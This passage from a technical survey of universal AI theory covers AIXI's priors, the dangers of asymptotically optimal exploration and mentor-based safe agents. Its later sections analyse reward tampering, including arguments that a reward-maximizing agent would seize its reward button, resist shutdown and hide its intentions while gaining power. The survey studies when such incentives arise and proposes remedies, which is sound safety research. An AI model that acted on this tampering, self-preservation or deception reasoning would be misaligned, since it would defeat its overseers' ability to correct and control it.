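The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes. Suppose each press of B carries a 1% risk of hell, and an agent presses B with probability 1/t at step t. The agent is certain to reach hell eventually, but the chance that it does so by step 1,000,000 is only about 13%. The chance reaches one half around step 10^30, which at a million steps per second would take more than a million times the age of the universe.

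Other ways of exploring are much faster. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that predicts its future reward directly, without modeling the environment, and acts at random at a constant rate. They prove that its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε if its exploration rate and other settings are suitable and its set of candidate predictors includes the correct one.

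Cohen and colleagues' theorems concern exact optimality, so they don't cover this agent. But because it acts randomly at a constant rate, it has at least a fixed chance of carrying out any short plan whenever the opportunity arises, so it tries everything even if there is a heaven. With two buttons and an exploration rate of 1%, it presses B by chance about once in 200 steps. If each press again carries a 1% risk of hell, the agent has at least an even chance of being there by about step 14,000.

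Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling also came to harm quickly when Cohen and colleagues tested them in mazes of 10 by 10 tiles, where a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The agents initially considered each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a reward dispenser or a trap, and they explored until they fell into the traps. However, each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, so the experiment is weak evidence about environments in which fatal mistakes are rare.

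### Agents that can rule something out

The proof works only for an agent that must do well in every computable environment, including those in which a useless action suddenly starts to yield reward. In a discussion of Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

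Both are partly right. Suppose again that each press of B carries a 1% risk of hell, and that the agent knows B either always gives a reward or never does. It can then find out which with one press, at a total risk of 1%. An agent that can't rule out a later change has to keep pressing, and its total risk approaches 100%. Background knowledge can therefore greatly reduce the risk. But it doesn't help if the first press may be fatal, as in Pit, and the agent knows nothing that distinguishes Pit from Prize.

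In the 2020 paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. Most people would say the child was right not to, which is a reason to reject asymptotic optimality as a goal for an agent that can come to permanent harm.

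The theorems don't predict that real AI systems will destroy themselves, because these systems run for a finite time and nobody has proved that they learn optimal behaviour in every computable environment. But suppose two environments look alike, and an untried action is very valuable in one and disastrous in the other. A method that is certain to find the best behaviour in the first is also certain to cause the disaster in the second. This argument needs only two environments and one action, not infinite time or the class of all computable environments, so it applies to real systems too.

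A proof that a learning method works when every mistake is reversible is therefore little evidence that it is safe when some mistakes aren't. Cohen and colleagues contrast such methods with algorithms that assume a particular kind of random noise, which often do only slightly worse when the real noise is different. An algorithm that assumes it can always recover may fail catastrophically because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

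AIXI avoids some of these risks because it may stop exploring, but Cohen pointed out in the forum discussion that this doesn't ensure the right balance between learning and safety.

### When mistakes are reversible

Asymptotic optimality implies low regret in environments without traps. Leike and colleagues proved this for environments that satisfy a condition called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the expected difference between their values at step t goes to zero as t grows.

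Recovery must therefore cost less and less as time passes, which depends on the discounting. Suppose that a reward of 1 is normally available at every step, but a mistake costs the agent ten steps without any reward. With γ = 0.9, those ten steps always carry 65% of the remaining weight, so this environment isn't recoverable, although every mistake in it is temporary. Leike and colleagues suggest giving the reward at step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon grow, but more slowly than the agent's age:

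| Step | Effective horizon for ε = 0.1 | Share of the remaining weight on the next ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 50 steps | 39% |
| 10,000 | About 470 steps | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | About 4,600 steps | 0.5% |

With this discounting, the ten-step penalty matters less and less, and the environment is recoverable. An environment is also recoverable whenever the horizon grows without limit, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always get back to the states it has left.

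The theorem assumes that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Under these conditions, if the environment is recoverable and the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the proof, asymptotic optimality ensures that the agent eventually does almost as well as possible from its current position. Recoverability ensures that this position is eventually almost as good as the one the best policy would have reached. The agent's expected value is therefore within ε of any other policy's from some step t₀ on, even if that policy has acted optimally from the start.

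It remains to turn this statement about discounted value into one about total reward. Leike and colleagues show that

regret after m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) × effective horizon at step m

The first term allows for losing all reward before t₀, and the last allows for poor performance at the end that the discounted values don't fully reflect. For ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the bound after a million steps is about 29,300, or 2.9% of the maximum possible reward. After 100 million steps, it is 1.1%. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the average loss per step goes to zero. The theorem gives no bound on t₀, so it gives no rate of learning.

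If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, the last term would remain a constant share of m and the argument would fail. An agent could then keep spending a fixed fraction of its life exploring.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another pays nothing, and an agent with γ = 0.9 plays the bad one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only 20 units in the first million steps, but its value falls short by at least 0.1 each time it plays the bad one, so it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

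If an environment isn't recoverable, even an agent that knows it perfectly can have high regret. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 per step for 50 steps and then 0 forever, and the other gives 0.9 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the first has a normalized discounted value of 0.995 and the second 0.9, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first. After 1,000 steps, its total reward is 50 instead of 900.

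Under suitable discounting, Thompson sampling therefore has low regret in every recoverable environment. Only the true environment has to be recoverable, so the agent's prior may include any number of environments with traps, which Hutter's guarantee for ergodic processes does not allow.

An agent can't safely test whether its own environment is recoverable, so someone else has to make sure that it is. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Until a child knows enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous, its parents try to arrange its surroundings so that it might break an arm but not its neck. Plaut and colleagues doubt that controlled settings are enough, because a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it leaves them. They write that guarantees become possible if one assumes that every error is recoverable, gives the agent prior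 knowledge of the dangers, or lets it ask for help.

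## Guarantees for agents that ask a mentor or act pessimistically

Most of the agents in this section have a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action for the agent. They usually aim to do as well as the mentor while asking it less and less often, and they do not try to be optimal in every computable environment. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the mentor or the environment.

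### Mentee

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee. It usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, as AIXI would, but when it explores, it lets a mentor choose the action.

Mentee's exploration rule resembles Inq's, but its expeditions are periods in which the mentor takes over. Each period of m steps adds

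1/(m²(m+1)) × the smaller of 1 and (η/m) × expected information gain

to the probability of asking, where η is a constant and the information gain covers both the environment and the mentor's policy. With η = 0.1, a one-step period with an expected gain of 2 bits adds 10%.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of asking the mentor goes to zero and its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. They assume a bounded effective horizon, a computable environment, a mentor whose policy has positive weight in Mentee's prior, and finite entropy for the priors over environments and over mentors.

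As in Inq's proof, Mentee eventually runs out of reasons to explore. By then, it accurately predicts what would happen if the mentor took over, and on-policy convergence makes its predictions about its own policy accurate too. Mentee chooses the policy it predicts will do best, so if it kept doing worse than the mentor, its predictions would show this.

However, the second result compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from wherever Mentee has ended up, and in hell the mentor would do no better. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while exploiting what it believes.

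This can happen in the toy class of Plain, Prize and Pit without contradicting either theorem. Suppose the true environment is Pit, and the mentor knows this and always presses A. Button A gives reward 0.5 in all three environments, so watching the mentor reveals nothing about B. Mentee also treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it doesn't infer from the mentor's behaviour that B is dangerous. The first time Mentee acts for itself, it still thinks the best plan is to try B once, and doing so sends it to hell.

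An unsafe mentor would make the exploration dangerous. If the mentor's policy is outside the class Mentee considers, the proof does not apply, and Mentee could stop asking while still misjudging what the mentor would achieve.

#### The grid-world experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the 10-by-10 mazes with permanent traps where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had come to harm. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The agents planned as in the earlier maze experiments, but with 1,200 simulated futures instead of 600.

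Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor or any of the three other agents. It asked the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). Its probability of asking fell slowly, and it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The conditions suited Mentee, whose class of possible mentors contained every policy that chooses at random from a fixed set of directions on each tile, including one that avoids the traps. The prior also favored caution, because an unknown tile was as likely to be a trap as a dispenser, and the penalty for a trap was far larger than the reward from a dispenser. A Bayes-optimal planner has good reason to avoid unknown tiles, so the experiment didn't test a case like Pit, where the Bayes-optimal action is the dangerous one.

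### Treating the advisor's choices as evidence of safety

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that draws conclusions from what its advisor avoids. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each combining a Markov decision process with a policy for the advisor. Each process has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one.

Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane", which means two things:

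- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run value, so it never enters a trap.
- In every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If the advisor would never take it under at least one of them, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. It then updates on both the advisor's action and the result, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

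If the environment is either A-heaven or B-heaven, the agent needs to delegate only once. A sane advisor starts with A in A-heaven and B in B-heaven, so its first action reveals the environment and also leads to heaven.

In the toy class, the agent delegates whenever its current hypothesis calls for B, because a sane advisor would never press B in Pit. If the advisor presses B, the agent rules out Pit. If ε is 0.1 and the advisor presses A 44 times in a row, Prize becomes unlikely, because an advisor in Prize would do this less than 1% of the time.

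Kosoy also proved a bound on regret. On a scale from 0 to 1,

regret ≤ constant × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, but the regret bound falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows only tenfold.

The constant grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so the bound does not extend to the infinite class of computable environments. The bound includes the small risk that the agent drops the true hypothesis by mistake and then misjudges which actions are safe.

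The agent can do much better than its advisor. With a row of slot machines, for example, no choice is a trap, so an advisor that picks machines at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always copied this advisor would keep getting less reward on average than the best machine gives, but the agent learns which machine is best.

The consequences depend on which part of sanity the advisor violates. An advisor that sometimes enters traps can cause a disaster when the agent delegates to it, and the agent also treats any action the advisor might take as safe. An overcautious advisor that never presses B in Prize would mislead the agent into ruling out Prize and pressing A from then on, which is safe but forgoes reward.

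### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, protect the agent by changing how it plans. Their agent adds its models of the world to a set, starting with the most probable, until the total probability it assigns them exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. A β closer to 1 makes the agent more pessimistic.

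In the toy class, this agent presses A whatever β is. Pressing A is worth 0.5 in every environment. Trying B once is worth only 0.45 in Plain, which the agent always considers because it is the most probable environment. The agent therefore needs a mentor to discover the prize.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks the mentor when the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose it draws Prize and a mentor that presses B, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The mentor's value is 1 and the worst-case value is 0.5, so the agent asks with probability 25%. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0.

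As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's policy belong to the classes the agent considers, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. They give no bound on how long either result takes to occur.

#### Unprecedented events

Their main safety theorem is that, for any event in a suitable class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make it happen.

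The proof uses an environment much like the punishing one in the dogmatic prior. This feared world behaves exactly like the true one until the event happens and then gives reward 0 forever. The argument has four steps:

1. Until the event happens, the feared world and the true one make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
2. If the feared world's weight is above 1 − β, the agent must be considering it, because the models it ignores have a total weight below 1 − β.
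3. Any policy that causes the event immediately then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.
4. Misleading observations could lower the feared world's weight, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/c of its initial value before the event happens is at most 1/c.

The probability that the agent never causes the event first is therefore at least

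1 − (1 − β)/(initial weight of the feared world)

If this weight is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. This would raise the weights of both the true world and the feared world, so the agent would not need to be as pessimistic.

The designers don't have to define the event or even know about it, but a program must be able to recognise it from the history and the latest action, within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of models. The mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger either, as long as the mentor doesn't cause the event. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with schemes in which a person watches and intervenes. A person who is very unlikely to cause a complicated disaster by accident may still fail to notice that a machine is about to cause one.

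The protection ends once the event has happened. If the mentor does something harmful and rewards continue, the agent rules out the world in which they would have stopped, and it may then do the same thing itself. Each such act by a careless mentor can remove another of the agent's reasons for caution.

The agent can also contribute to an event that the mentor completes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer will therefore eventually become 99% certain that the choices aren't fair, which would probably never happen if the mentor made all of them. But by the safety theorem, a very pessimistic agent probably doesn't make the choice that makes the observer 99% certain, so the mentor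 probably does. A trusted mentor might similarly complete a disaster that the agent had made possible.

#### Pessimism in later work

The same approach works for an agent that only imitates a demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses a learner that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, including every model whose probability is above α. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, this probability is at least 99%.

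*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies such an imitator to agents that maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from a trusted person's behaviour. In practice, the penalty has to use a model of that person. Suppose an agent is certain to take an action that the person would never take. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would be infinite if it used the person's actual policy. But if an ordinary Bayesian imitator still gives the action a probability of 0.001, the penalty is only about 6.9, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

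If α is small enough, a pessimistic imitator constrains the agent at least as strongly as the person's actual policy would. But the agent must be allowed to choose no action, so someone may have to keep supervising it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses the universal prior to make its agent cautious. The agent stops its reward-maximizing policy from acting whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or below. The value falls this low at any moment that a sufficiently short program can pick out, such as the first occurrence of an easily described event, because the prior gives substantial weight to environments that change at such moments, including some in which rewards turn negative. The maximizing policy also never takes an action that leads directly to such a moment. The agent still takes most of its actions from that policy, because its expected value rarely falls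 so low.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Bayesian agents need a prior that covers the true world, and their calculations are usually intractable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* avoids both problems with an assumption called local generalization. If two situations are a distance d apart and the agent handles one with the mentor's action from the other, the risk of catastrophe changes by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

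In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its regret is the probability that the mentor avoids catastrophe in every round minus the probability that the agent does. The agent should become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks must go to zero.

Local generalization alone is not enough for this. Suppose L is 1, situations are random points between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which of two actions is safe. The other action's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, with an average of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections, and has to guess in the others. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000,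 while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is not too varied. One such class contains the policies that take one action below some threshold and another above it, provided the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The agent learns to predict the mentor by asking at random times. It also asks whenever no earlier answer from a similar situation supports the action it is about to take. Its predictions make mistakes rare, and the second kind of query limits the harm from each one, so the total regret goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

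#### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues extended this to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. They compared the total rewards of an agent and a mentor that start from the same state, so an agent that falls into a trap has high regret. They proved that if an algorithm's regret for catastrophes is at most R under every definition of catastrophe, its regret for reward is at most (T + 1) × R.

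For situations described by n numbers, both the regret for reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Growth | Value for a million steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | T^(201/202) | 934,000 | 93% |

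The average regret per step and the rate of asking both go to zero in every row. But for situations as complex as a camera image, the bounds allow the agent to ask almost all the time for any realistic period. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could greatly improve the bounds.

The agent must also measure perfectly how similar a new state is to earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar, and the agent could act confidently when it should ask its mentor. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem.

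Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for a million rounds. Over those rounds, an agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would have almost no regret. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

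### Doing nothing instead of asking

A mentor may not be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can instead abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The paper assumes that this policy does well in one familiar situation and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

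An agent that begins by trying the policy regardless of the situation can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very far from the familiar one, even a cautious agent can't safely find out whether the policy works there, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

The algorithm abstains in situations further than ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this distance is about 13.8, so the loss from a single mistake is at most about 13.8 × L. Within that distance, the algorithm divides the situations into small cells and uses the policy in each cell until the results show that it does harm there. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero.

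The algorithm needs to know L, because if the reward falls more steeply than assumed, a trial inside the supposedly safe region could be catastrophic. Abstaining must also be harmless. A trading program can usually skip a trade, but a surgical robot can't always stop safely halfway through an operation.

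## What the results mean for safety arguments about ideal agents

Most of the negative results about AIXI use the same construction. Each proof starts with one environment and builds a second that the agent can't distinguish from the first until it takes a particular action. That action is good in one environment and bad in the other.

Prize and Pit are enough to show three ways such a pair can undermine a claim of optimality. Always pressing A has a value of 0.5 in both environments, while pressing B has a value of 1 in Prize and 0 in Pit.

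- Pareto optimality allows both policies, because each does better in one of the environments.
- Maximizing expected value selects one of them, but the choice depends on the prior. The agent presses B if it gives Prize a probability above one half.
- Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to press B, since it would otherwise miss the higher reward in Prize. If the environment is Pit, the agent loses everything.

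The main theorems differ in the same way:

| Result | Environments that look alike | What fails | Would a better prior help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy is Pareto optimal | Two that reward different actions after the same history | The criterion excludes no policy | No, because the criterion ignores the prior |
| AIXI can follow a dogma forever | The original mixture and a copy that punishes disobedience | AIXI's behaviour depends on the prior | Yes |
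| Legg–Hutter rankings can reverse | A-heaven and B-heaven | The ranking depends on the reference machine | Yes, if people agree on the machine |
| AIXI is not asymptotically optimal | Detour and Late Heaven | AIXI stops exploring too soon | No, this happens under every universal prior |
| Asymptotically optimal agents try everything | The true environment and one in which the next attempt leads to heaven | The criterion demands ruinous exploration | Only one that rules some environments out completely |

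The indifference prior relies on symmetry between actions, while the Gödel prior relies on a limit to what formal proofs can establish.

### Would AIXI seize its reward button?

Some safety arguments start from what AIXI would do and conclude that very capable agents would do the same. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a case in which AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever it does something they like. AIXI would then try to take control of the button, because that earns more reward than working out what the programmers want. It might behave well during training while planning to take control after deployment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a related argument that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, however they administered rewards.

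Interfering with the source of reward is called reward tampering or wireheading. Whether AIXI would try it depends on the prior, as an informal analysis by Cohen and Hutter helps to show. They consider an agent that receives rewards its operators enter at a keyboard and that might model this arrangement in two ways. In the keyboard model, the reward is whatever someone types, so the agent could get more reward by seizing the keyboard. In the benign model, the reward depends on satisfying the operators, so seizing the keyboard would bring little reward. Cohen and Hutter expect a Bayesian agent to experiment with tampering to find out which model is right.

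But the two models can predict the same rewards for as long as the agent leaves the keyboard alone. Ordinary work then does not change their relative weights from those in the prior. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step and successful tampering earns 1 forever. If a failed attempt loses the agent only one reward, the agent faces the same choice as in Plain and Prize, and tries tampering if the keyboard model's probability is above 9% for γ = 0.9 or 1% for γ = 0.99. If the operators permanently shut the agent down after a failed attempt, the probability has to be above 50%.

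| Length of the keyboard model's program, compared with the benign model's | Probability of the keyboard model | Tries if failure costs one reward, γ = 0.9 | Tries if failure costs one reward, γ = 0.99 | Tries if failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits shorter | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 bits longer | 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 bits longer | 6% | No | Yes | No |
| 7 bits longer | 0.8% | No | No | No |

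A change of reference machine can easily shift program lengths by a few bits, so the claim that AIXI would take the reward button is incomplete without a prior. Under a dogmatic prior that favours honest work, AIXI would leave the button alone as long as it expected honest work to yield reasonably high reward.

Even given these theorems, an agent that maximizes reward will tamper if it thinks that success is likely enough and the loss from failure small enough. *Embedded Agency* includes part of this condition when it concludes that the agent will want control if it "understands the situation." On-policy convergence does not guarantee this understanding, but the agent may reach it by generalizing. If it has learned how keyboards and computers work, a model in which its own keyboard is an exception probably needs a longer program. The conclusion is therefore plausible for many reasonable priors,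 though not for all.

Very large rewards also make the prior matter less. *AIXIjs* includes a maze with a tile that lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads about 10^16, while the ordinary dispenser in its other mazes gives 100. A one-in-a-trillion chance of getting 10^16 at every step is worth 10,000 per step, so the program for a model in which the tile alters the sensors could be about 40 bits longer and the agent would still try the tile. In the standard theory, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a large reward cannot outweigh a small probability in this way.

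#### Arguments from incentives

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses causal diagrams, which show which parts of a system affect which others, to find ways an agent could get reward. This method does not need a universal prior. In one hypothetical example, an agent is supposed to learn whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds. It finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and preventing anyone from correcting it. The analysis makes no detailed assumptions about what kind of agent would discover this, and none of the theorems about AIXI contradicts it. It shows that the opportunity exists, but whether an agent takes it depends on what the agent believes.

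*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and calls tampering a "uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously. People might shut the agent down if they caught it tampering, so it would first have to gain enough power to resist them and hide its intentions until then. The paper argues that the mere possibility of future tampering would therefore give the agent strong incentives to preserve itself and deceive people.

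This argument concerns a trained agent that pursues the rewards its training led it to expect, so it doesn't depend on AIXI's prior. But the agent must believe more than that a takeover could succeed. If honest work earns 0.5 per step, a successful takeover earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the agent must think success is more likely than failure. The discount factor also matters. With γ = 0.99, a takeover that is 500 steps away and certain to succeed adds only about 0.003 to the agent's present value, so losing even a little reward while preparing for it would make it unattractive. With γ = 0.9999, it adds about 0.48. The argument is thus much stronger for agents that plan far ahead and have good reason to expect success.

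Proposed remedies also depend on the agent's beliefs. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value. A constraint on its actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to tamper. *Embedded Agency* favours agents that judge outcomes with an estimated utility function and reports that the problem vanishes for them. People must specify the prior over values that those estimates come from. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent refrains from tampering if it gives the benign model enough weight to include it among its worst cases. They present this as a plausible motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter.

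### Would a more intelligent agent do the same?

A similar argument relies on intelligence in general. *AIXIjs* states that a "sufficiently intelligent" reinforcement learner will be motivated to take control of its reward signal or sensors. Everitt and Hutter ask how to design good goals for "arbitrarily intelligent agents" and argue that reinforcement learning gives such agents an incentive to tamper. Both use "intelligent" informally. If it meant "having a high Legg–Hutter score", the argument would have to specify a reference machine, because an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on some machines.

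Even if the reference machine were fixed, a very high score would not show whether an agent tampers when it has the chance. Suppose that the environments in which the agent ever gets a chance to tamper have a total weight of 0.001. A policy that never tampers but copies AIXI in all other environments then scores at most 0.001 less than AIXI. Our own world presumably takes a long program to describe, so its weight in the score is tiny.

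Discounting adds to the problem. With γ = 0.9, a policy that copies AIXI for the first 44 steps scores within 0.01 of it, whatever it does afterwards. AIXI has to keep maximizing expected reward after every history it can reach, but an agent whose score is only close to AIXI's does not. A safety argument that holds for AIXI may therefore fail for agents with nearly the same intelligence score.

The more modest claim that a capable system could find a way to tamper with its reward doesn't need a universal measure of intelligence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that people can easily see how tampering produces reward, and finds no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not see it too. Whether the system would tamper depends on its goals and its beliefs about the consequences.

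### Would it learn the right behaviour in the end?

Another argument is that an agent will make mistakes but experience will correct them. Cohen and colleagues had this argument in mind when they chose to study all computable environments. They write that if their theorem covered only simple environments with finitely many states, one could expect the danger to go away in practice as AI advances, as with crashes of self-driving cars. Because their theorem is general, they concluded that safe exploration is a fundamental problem.

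The theorem shows that an agent that will eventually behave optimally is not necessarily safe. It may do irreversible damage first, and its later behavior may be optimal only because no action could make things worse. The argument from eventual optimality to safety still works where mistakes are recoverable.

Even then, the "right behaviour" is whatever earns the most reward. If tampering earned a reward of 1 at every step and the opportunity remained open, an agent that kept doing honest work for 0.5 per step would not be asymptotically optimal. Even if tampering earned less than honest work, an agent to which the Try Everything Lemma applies would have to keep trying it.

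The argument that an ideal agent would tamper is therefore stronger for Inq than for AIXI. AIXI may have a prior that keeps it from ever touching the button, while Inq would keep experimenting with the button under any prior its guarantee allows. Inq's additional exploration would correct false beliefs about untried actions, including beliefs that happened to keep people safe.

### Views on what AIXI is good for

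Despite their negative results, Leike and Hutter wrote that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, although it is a relative theory. Both claims can be true if the gold standard is a method. Given a prior, a discount scheme and unlimited computing power, AIXI defines what maximizing expected reward means, but it does not determine which prior to use.

Leike and Hutter didn't have a replacement criterion either. They doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good one, since BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They ended by asking what would make a good optimality criterion for generally intelligent agents.

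*From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers including Hutter, Legg and Orseau, uses AIXI as an upper limit for reasoning about superintelligence. Extrapolating from present systems could be misleading if superintelligence turns out to be very different, so the report also works down from AIXI, which it places at the top of a continuum of Legg–Hutter scores. It uses the score to give its definitions some grounding, but says that this use is not literal.

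AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Because this bound applies to an average over environments, it does not limit what an agent can achieve in our particular world. In Prize, for example, an AIXI whose prior keeps it from pressing B earns half as much as a much simpler agent that always presses B.

*From AGI to ASI* also states that AIXI is guaranteed to eventually outperform more specialized algorithms as the set of tests broadens towards the Legg–Hutter score. The guarantee holds only if the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

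The report discusses the choice of machine only briefly. It says that people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit because of the invariance theorem, but that it may matter in practice. The invariance argument holds for prediction but not for AIXI. The report suggests a possible remedy, which is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on them. This could correct many false beliefs, including beliefs about actions that other people have taken and recorded. It would not correct a belief about an action nobody has tried, or a dogma that takes effect only after the data end.

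The report discusses shortcomings of AIXI, including its incomputability and its separation from the environment, but does not mention the dogmatic prior, Orseau's theorem or the conflict between asymptotic optimality and traps. These omissions matter most when someone uses AIXI to predict what a superintelligence would do, and less when they use it only to illustrate that intelligence could far exceed the human level.

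Researchers who study embedded agency, the problem of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, value AIXI partly because it leaves embeddedness out. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game by pressing buttons and does not believe that the game is simulating him. However, dogmatic priors and traps cause trouble even when agent and environment are completely separate, so embedding the agent does not by itself remove them.

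#### Does the theory apply to trained systems?

A sceptic could object that theories of ideal agents tell us little about systems trained on data, and researchers who use AIXI concede much of this objection. *From AGI to ASI* describes a significant gap between the theory and current practice, and says the theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build an engine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that an ideal Bayesian agent updates exactly on one unbroken history, while developers typically train neural networks by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes. Whether such training can reliably approximate ideal prediction is an open problem.

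There may still be a connection between AIXI and trained systems. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training a large model to predict huge amounts of data can be seen as approximating a universal predictor with limited resources. Adding planning to such a model would follow AIXI's general design. If this comparison supports optimism about what trained systems can achieve, it is also a reason to take AIXI's weaknesses seriously. A model could predict recorded events very well and still be wrong about what would happen if it took an action the records don't cover.

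### Papers that change the model

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that model whole universes containing themselves and predict their own actions as well as their observations. AIXI considers only computable environments, and none of these contains another AIXI because AIXI is not computable. The new framework uses a larger class that includes universes with agents of the same kind, so its agents can form accurate beliefs about one another.

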